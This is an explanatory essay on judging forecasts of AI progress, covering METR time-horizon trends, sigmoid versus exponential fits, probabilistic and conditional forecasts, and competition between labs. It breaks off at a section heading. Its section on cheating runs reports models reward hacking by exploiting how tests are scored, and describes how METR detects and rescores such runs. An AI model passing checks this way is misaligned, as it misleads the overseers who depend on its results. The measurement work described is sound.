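# Evaluating Forecasts of AI Progress: Trends, Investment, Competition and Claims of Inevitability

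## What a forecast of AI progress claims

A forecast of AI progress is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or about what will follow from their use. Researchers, AI companies, investors, economists and governments all make such forecasts. They use different evidence, including test scores over time, spending on chips and data centers, surveys of experts, and models of how rival companies behave. Their dates can differ by decades. Some of this difference comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good deal comes from people making different kinds of claims in nearly the same words.

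One forecast, "AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028", derives from work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless stated otherwise), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper chose one month, counted as 167 working hours, as a milestone, partly because a new employee starts to do enough useful work to justify their pay after about that long.

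Nearly every word of the sentence needs defining. "Complete" could mean succeeding half the time or almost always. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so at the pace of growth they measured, requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the date by 14 to 18 months. "Month-long" depends on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for large projects, a contractor's month of work would take a maintainer about 9 to 33 hours. "Software projects" might mean self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, or the kind of work Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, where goals change halfway and colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well. "By 2028" could mean before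 the year begins or before it ends; here it means before it ends.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Even when its terms are defined, a forecast can be about a capability, its deployment or its effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the think tank RAND, separates these three targets. A capability exists once some system can perform the task in question, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products or routine work. Effects on society begin when the use of AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

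In one example, a computer scientist predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. They may both be right. Similarly, one person might expect a model in late 2028 that finishes a 167-hour software project half the time, while another expects software firms to employ about as many programmers in 2030 as they do now. These forecasts could both be right too, because a firm with such a model would still have to find out which half of the projects failed, decide who answers for the errors and reorganize its teams. To find out whether the two people disagree, one could ask both the same question, such as what share of month-long projects software firms will hand to AI in 2030.

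It is unclear how long the gaps last. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Signing up for a chatbot is only a small part of deployment, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), which draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, argues that most failures happen after an organization has decided to adopt a technology, while it is trying to put it to use. Some effects come before deployment. An AI that can break into computer networks matters as soon as it exists, which is why Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to capability and labor policy to economic data.

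Readers often treat a forecast of one thing as a forecast of another. Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk of automation began with a small panel of machine-learning experts judging which of 70 jobs were "completely automatable" in 2013. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) objects that inferring job losses from this estimate requires assuming that firms adopt AI quickly and efficiently.

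The RAND survey makes a similar mistake. Language models drafted most of its prose, and although its human authors checked the citations, its summaries are worth comparing with the originals. It reports that AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor", and says the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky quotes an earlier round of the researcher survey, which asked when all occupations would be "fully automatable", a question about capability rather than deployment. That round had a similarly strange gap, between about 2061 and about 2138, and Karnofsky concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard. The 69-year gap in the RAND survey's figures is therefore poor evidence of a deployment lag. It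 mostly shows how much a change of wording can affect experts' answers.

A forecast of AI "capability" can be about performance on tests or on live work. In February 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at about 12 hours. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's own agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these to show that benchmark forecasts badly overstate what AI does at work. Someone who forecasts the METR chart and someone who forecasts OpenAI's internal success rate would contradict each other only if they also disagreed about how fast the real-work figure is rising. Naam does argue that it is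 rising much more slowly. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

### The sentence as a trend projection

If a forecast is about capability on the kind of task METR uses, its most modest version is that the line through past models' time horizons, if extended, reaches 167 hours around 2028. This is extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data to dates not yet observed.

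The pattern is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If a horizon starts at h and has a doubling time of d days, then after t days it is h × 2^(t/d). Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days, and a horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. At that rate, growing from 110 minutes to 167 hours, a factor of about 91 or six and a half doublings, would take a little under three years and nine months. Counting from early 2025, the horizon would reach 167 hours in late 2028.

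Their central estimate was later, mid-2029, because they projected from the fitted line and o3 was above it. They gave an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction puts the later end at mid-2031. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date up to 2027 or even late 2026, but that faster trend was based on just seven models. "By 2028" is therefore earlier than their central estimate but later than the estimate from recent models.

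Many things grow along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling on the simplest sigmoid. Here are two invented horizons that both start at 1 hour, one doubling forever and one with a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential (hours) | Sigmoid (hours) |
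|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |

The curves differ by only about 6% after three periods, but by the eighth, one is more than three times the other. Real measurements are far too noisy to detect a 6% difference. METR's 95% interval for the 12-hour figure above, for example, ran from roughly 5 hours to 66. A good fit to past data therefore cannot show which curve a technology is on, and anyone who expects a ceiling needs a separate reason to put it at a particular height.

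Errors in the data or the fit would count against the projection. When METR (2026) revised its test suite, it found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. New models that fell well below the trend line would also count against the projection, because they would show that the pattern had changed. But someone who only reports where the line goes has not yet predicted that AI will follow it.

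### As a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome only if stated conditions hold, for example, "If the trend continues, and if performance on these tasks carries over to real ones, AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028." Kwa and colleagues attach both of these conditions to their extrapolation. Another common condition is that capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets (here mainly data centers and chips), keeps growing.

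A conditional forecast is refuted only if its conditions hold and the predicted outcome doesn't happen. Suppose a forecast predicts AI that can do month-long tasks if spending keeps growing. If spending collapses in 2027 and no such AI appears, nobody has learned whether the forecast was right. A vague condition, such as "barring major disruption", can excuse any miss because the forecaster can always claim it wasn't met. Forecasters therefore need to write down their conditions beforehand, and outsiders need to be able to check them. Growth in spending is a better condition than "if the trend continues", which comes close to assuming the answer.

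Conditional forecasts also have a practical advantage. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, which means comparing several conditional forecasts.

### As a probability

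The forecast "There is a 60% chance that AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028" already allows for the trend breaking. It leaves a 40% chance that AI won't complete them by then, so a single miss is only weak evidence against it. Forecasters who give probabilities are better judged on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 60% to fifty different claims and only ten come true, the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

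A single result can still be evidence about which of two forecasters to trust more. Suppose one gave a claim an 80% chance of coming true and the other gave it 40%. If the claim comes true, the evidence favors the first forecaster by two to one. If it fails, the evidence favors the second by three to one, because the second gave failure a 60% chance and the first gave it only 20%.

A forecaster can also spread probability over a range of values. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and in March, with ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her numbers were much too conservative.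 A final figure above 40 hours would not by itself refute her forecast, because she gave that outcome a 20% chance. Repeated misses in the same direction would be more damaging, and the "again" in her title indicates that she had underestimated AI capabilities before.

### As an inevitability claim

The strongest version is that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028, whatever people choose to do. An inevitability claim covers every choice open to governments, companies and voters, so it is false if even one feasible course of action would prevent or delay the outcome. If such an AI arrived on schedule, that would not confirm the claim, because the other three versions fit that result equally well. If the speaker drops the date, the AI's failure to arrive can never count against the claim.

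Forecasts that sound like claims of inevitability are often qualified. Karnofsky calls AI that could automate scientific research "inevitable", but he puts the word in quotation marks and makes the forecast conditional on "continued advances in society and computing". In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported a "naive extrapolation" suggesting that AI that fully automates its own improvement might be less than a year away. He then listed ways it could fail to happen, starting with governments or the labs themselves stopping the work.

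People who claim that AI progress is inevitable usually confuse determinism with fatalism. Determinism is the view that earlier causes, including people's choices, fix what happens. Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone chooses. Suppose a house survives a fire because a neighbor called the fire brigade. Even if earlier causes fixed all of this, including the neighbor's decision to call, it does not follow that the house would have survived without the call. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus gave much the same reply to an ancient argument that a patient who is fated to recover has no reason to see a doctor. His answer was that the patient may be fated to recover by seeing the doctor.

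A determinist can hold that the present state of the world already settles what software work AI will do in 2028, and still accept that AI would do less of it if governments closed the data centers. Fatalism needs separate evidence that every available choice leads to the same outcome. Such evidence exists for the death of the sun. Astronomers can estimate its date, and no policy anyone could adopt today would change it. AI models, by contrast, exist only because people decide to fund, build and train them.

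### Rivals, and forecasts that change what they predict

A subtler argument for inevitability is based on competition and uses two terms from game theory. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in each situation that might arise. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, two AI companies might each choose to race (develop at full speed) or pace (deliberately develop more slowly so that safety work can keep up). If both pace, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paced. This equilibrium depends on the payoffs, although it can seem inevitable to the companies. If any company that raced lost 2 points, the only equilibrium would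 be for both to pace.

The case for pacing depends on hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time if it has not already occurred. A hazard of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. Halving the hazard while doubling the length of the dangerous period leaves that chance almost unchanged, so pacing reduces the total risk only if it cuts the hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the period.

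In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. Voicing support is easy, and whether it lasts depends on what each company would gain by breaking away.

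Forecasts can alter such decisions and so affect the outcomes they predict. This effect, called reflexivity, can make an outcome more or less likely. A prediction of overflowing hospitals may lead a government to close schools, which keeps the hospitals from overflowing. In AI, Sarma and colleagues see the opposite effect, in which the firms that make the boldest forecasts are often those investing most, and the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other.

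### The kinds of evidence

Different claims about AI progress call for different evidence. Measured trends show what models can do now and how quickly that has been changing, and the history of other technologies helps in judging when such a trend can be extended. Data on chips, electric power, training data and money bear on how long the growth can continue. Investment partly reflects what people with capital at stake expect, but it also reflects their fear of falling behind. Game-theoretic models work out what rival developers would do under given payoffs, and experiments and company records show whether real people and firms behave that way. Claims of inevitability depend on whether any feasible choice would change the outcome. The record of past forecasts shows how often people who made similar claims were right.

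## Trends in measured AI capability

METR first converts each model's successes and failures on a set of tasks into a time horizon, then fits a trend line through the horizons of successive models. Most disputes about the line concern a particular step in one of these calculations.

### From test runs to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks lasting between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems, each set at eight hours. One 56-minute task was to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task was to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

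Professionals with about five years' experience then attempted most of these tasks, in over 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. (A geometric mean averages logarithms, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. Software scored the attempts, and the researchers converted every score into a success or a failure, setting the threshold at human performance. They then used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of success:

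p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length t. The regression estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × e^(−1.39/β). If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, β is about 0.86, and the model succeeds about 65% of the time on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 35% of the time on tasks twice as long as that horizon.

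Much of a 50% success rate reflects differences between tasks of the same length, rather than even odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page for its current estimates, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

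### From horizons to a trend

To find the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log h = a + b × release date

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope, b. The researchers' estimate of 207 days has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which they calculated by randomly resampling their tasks and runs 10,000 times. They had more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together. Such an error has a limited effect on forecast dates. If every estimated horizon were ten times too long, the corrected trend line would reach a given length 3.3 doublings later, a delay of a little under two years.

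An error in the slope matters more. On its revised suite of 228 tasks, METR calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023, and 88.6 days for those since 2024. Some of this steepening came from the new tasks, which widened the gap between older and newer models by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

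On the revised suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours, or 10,020 minutes) would require about a 31-fold increase, or 4.97 doublings.

| Models used for the slope | Days per doubling | Days to reach 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 977 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 650 | September 2027 |
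| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 440 | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the projected date by 17 months. The starting horizon is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly one doubling in each direction, which shifts the date either way by about three months on the fastest trend line and six to eight months on the slowest.

All of these inputs predate March 3, 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a regression penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. According to Metavert's web page *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell in the same proportion, the dates in the table would be three to eight weeks later. The slopes may also have changed, since the mistake may not have affected every model equally.

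### Readings since May 2026

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For the next six months, METR could not reliably measure further improvement.

METR published a new suite on November 20, adding tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original. The exponential trend continued on tasks that software can check, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The technology writer Hamza Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish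 tasks of about one working week, and that the doubling time was about 110 days.

This offers a check on the table above, because none of its slopes used a model from 2026. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, 283 days after Opus 4.5. For that date, the slope since 2019 projects a horizon of about 14 hours, the slope since 2023 about 24, and the slope since 2024 about 49. If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, Astra was between the last two projections and closer to 49. Reaching 167 hours would take about two more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would come around April 2027. The figures are secondhand and the tasks have changed since January, so this date could easily be off by several months, but the slope since 2019 has still been a poor guide to 2026.

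The new suite also included tasks that require judgment, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has yet shown a comparable trend for deciding which research is worth doing.

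### Is the curve a sigmoid?

The most detailed case against an exponential reading came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's results for 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons:

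h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The parameter γ is the curve's ceiling, and the other two parameters set its steepness and timing. Kwa and colleagues had reported that fitting a sigmoid put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

Ge and colleagues also built a two-component model to explain why growth might look exponential even if it is about to stop. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first in a line of models trained specifically to reason through a problem in writing before answering. They proposed that the underlying language models had been reaching their limits around that time, and that the new skill kept overall progress going. In their formula, a model's horizon is a constant times B × (1 + γ₂ × R), where B is base capability and R is reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and R is zero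 for models that do not reason in this way. The fit put the inflection point for base capability at November 21, 2024, and for reasoning at June 6, 2026.

A theorem supports the general idea. Suppose k technologies multiply together, each follows a sigmoid over time x, and their inflection points come at α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2. Ge and colleagues proved three things about the product:

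- Before time 0 it grows like e^(kx), which is exponential growth at rate k.
- Between time 0 and kα it is roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²), so its growth rate is about k − x/α.
- After kα it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

With three technologies, the growth rate starts at 3 and drops by about 1 as each technology passes its inflection point, until no technology is left to drive growth. Exponential progress continues only if people keep inventing new technologies.

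The theorem fits METR's data less well than it first appears to. The percentage growth rate of a sigmoid, or of any product of sigmoids, always falls, but METR's doubling time had shortened from 196.5 days over the whole period to 88.6 days since 2024. The two-component formula can produce such a speedup, but only because its reasoning term starts partway through and is added to 1, a feature the theorem leaves out.

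#### Why the errors cannot settle it

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. The square root of this error gives the typical size of the difference in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two components, both sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 |
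| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two components, flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two components, both exponential | 2874.67 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has a clear lead in the comparison, but the way the curves were fitted and scored favored it, whether or not it is the right curve. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. A 20% miss is about one minute for the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, and about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. After squaring, the second miss counts roughly a thousand times as much. METR fitted its line to logarithms, which treat the two misses as equal, but the comparison scored that line in minutes. The single sigmoid was the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimizing squared error in minutes, the quantity in the table.

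The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Raising a sigmoid's ceiling without limit turns it into an exponential, so if both curves are fitted to minimize the same error, the sigmoid can always match the exponential's error on the data used for fitting. Its error will usually be slightly lower even if growth really is exponential. The last row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-component exponential is more flexible than METR's simple one, but its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the success or failure of individual runs instead of to the horizons.

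The measurements are also noisy. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within five minutes of such estimates may be fitting their errors as much as any trend.

Ge and colleagues conceded most of this. They called the comparison unfair, noted that they had tested every curve only on the data used to fit it, and said that data alone could not rule out either kind of growth. They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. METR replies on its page of current estimates that the data show no slowdown in growth, and that when only the left side of a sigmoid is visible, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it does not rule one out.

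#### What later models did to the fitted ceiling

The sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes that July. A curve that misses by about five minutes on average must have passed close to 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling was near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

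Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of the last model in the study, and METR estimated its time horizon on the same task suite at 289 minutes. The interval around that estimate included the ceiling of about 200 minutes. In February 2026, the month of the preprint, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but METR had changed its tasks by then. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about five hours, which is roughly the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Mythos Preview's 16 hours and Astra's working week are well above the adjusted ceiling.

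The two-component model's forecast held up only slightly longer. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. Kwa and colleagues' central date of mid-2029 for a 167-hour horizon implies a horizon of a little over four hours in July 2026. Several models had passed that length months earlier, so both the two-component forecast and METR's original trend line were too low.

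The predicted ceiling was wrong, but the accompanying warning about extrapolating from a good fit still holds. Ge and colleagues' claim that growth will stop without new breakthroughs is harder to judge. If whatever produced the gains of 2026 can be called another breakthrough, no outcome could refute the claim. To make it testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance what counts as a new component and how much the existing ones can raise capability.

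### Few long tasks, and who timed them

Logistic regression estimates a model's horizon as the task length beyond which the model fails more often than it succeeds. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that length. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 21 hours. With 31 such tasks, the upper end fell to about 12 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less and that METR needed much longer ones.

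The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks are so contrived that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. His objection to the sample casts much more doubt on the level of the horizons than on their growth rate. If the testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if that ratio varied with task length.

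Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had estimated the times. They found that models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest problems in particular. This would have made the weaker models' horizons too short, so progress since then would have looked faster than it was.

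The growth in time horizons doesn't seem to be peculiar to METR's tasks, though Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon on such contrived tasks is weak evidence of how a model would handle 12 hours of someone's job. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points, though the data were often weaker.

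### Runs that pass by cheating

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting how it is scored instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. In the January revision, METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on.

These decisions can change a horizon substantially when the success curve is shallow. Suppose a model passes half of its runs on 16-hour tasks, and reviewers decide that one run in ten passed by cheating. Its success rate falls from 50% to 40%. If β stays at 0.6, roughly its value for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, the 50% horizon falls from 16 hours to about eight. That removes a full doubling, or almost four months of progress at the latest pace. Readers will prefer the higher figure if they see an ingenious shortcut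 as a sign of capability, or the lower one if they want to know how much useful work the model can do.

### Success at 50% and at 80%

In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizon. The two have not always risen together in later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The regression gives each model a single slope, so failures on short, easy tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon even when a model does well on long tasks.

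The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph demanding only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He adds that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at that level, and that they could still measure plenty of improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours, well within the range of the old suite. The 80% series could therefore have kept registering improvement after the 50% series no longer could. Horizons at much higher success rates are harder to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

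On real work, the measured pace of progress may also depend on the success rate chosen. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23% and 13% in March. Putting the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period.

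Two ranges of task length provide little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far below both ranges. But the October figure agrees with Naam's. After allowing for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, he estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His case against benchmark forecasts therefore looks sound at 80% success. At 50%, OpenAI's figures show fairly rapid growth, though from a much lower level than METR's.

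Success rates also vary considerably around the averages. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Consistency is also a problem. ShellBench, which tests agents on everyday tasks involving things like email, calendars and receipts, runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

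### Saturated benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks measure the percentage of questions a model gets right. This score cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten, even if models keep improving at a constant rate. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable.

In an invented example, a model's capability rises by 2 units each period, and the model takes two tests, one with a difficulty of 0 and one with a difficulty of 4. Its score on each test is σ(capability − difficulty).

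| Capability | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% |

Capability rose by the same amount from each row to the next, but either test alone would give a misleading picture of progress. Scores on the easier test almost stop rising after the third row, while scores on the harder test rise very little at first and then jump suddenly.

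Benchmark design can make the leap look even more sudden. Kwa and colleagues point out that the creators of some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, deliberately kept the questions that the best models of the day got wrong, so scores began unusually low. Models have also saturated some of the tests that researchers use to estimate time horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies a similar method to tasks that models answer without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of its 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5, and the sigmoid curve relating success to task length became less suitable.

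A time horizon avoids the 100% limit because a task can be any length, but in practice the longest tasks in the suite set a similar limit, as METR found in May.

Another remedy is to combine many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, does this with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The calculation roughly reverses the example above, starting from the scores and estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Models that get middling scores on both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old test saturates.

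METR's formula has nearly the same structure as Epoch's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch infers it from models' scores. Epoch's index can therefore include tests that nobody has timed, but its points don't represent amounts of time. A straight line on the index also shouldn't count as a separate discovery of exponential growth, because both scales are built so that steady exponential progress appears as a straight line.

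People have tried to convert between index scores and time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the same rule applied to the 50% horizon, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to 16 or 17 points a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR later used longer tasks and got a similar result, a working week, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the conversion relied on METR's earlier results.

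The index can also make a jump in the horizon look less dramatic. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, which alarmed many people who saw METR's chart, was close to the trend on Epoch's broader measure. Some of that difference may arise because METR tests mostly software work, in which Mythos Preview was particularly strong. Noise in METR's longest horizons probably explains some of it too.

The main evidence that the index itself is speeding up comes from inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks. Their report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on November 5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the index, capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall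 estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

Much of the case depends on models that the public cannot use. Zvi observes that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was 1.7. The result may also be inflated by the choice of comparison period, since METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow. METR also acknowledged that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement.

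Outsiders can do little to resolve these doubts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who said that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called for far more and better concrete evidence. A doubling of the pace is plausible and consistent with the shorter doubling times on METR's public chart, but that chart tracks similar checkable tasks, so it could share the same bias.

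## When extending a trend is reasonable

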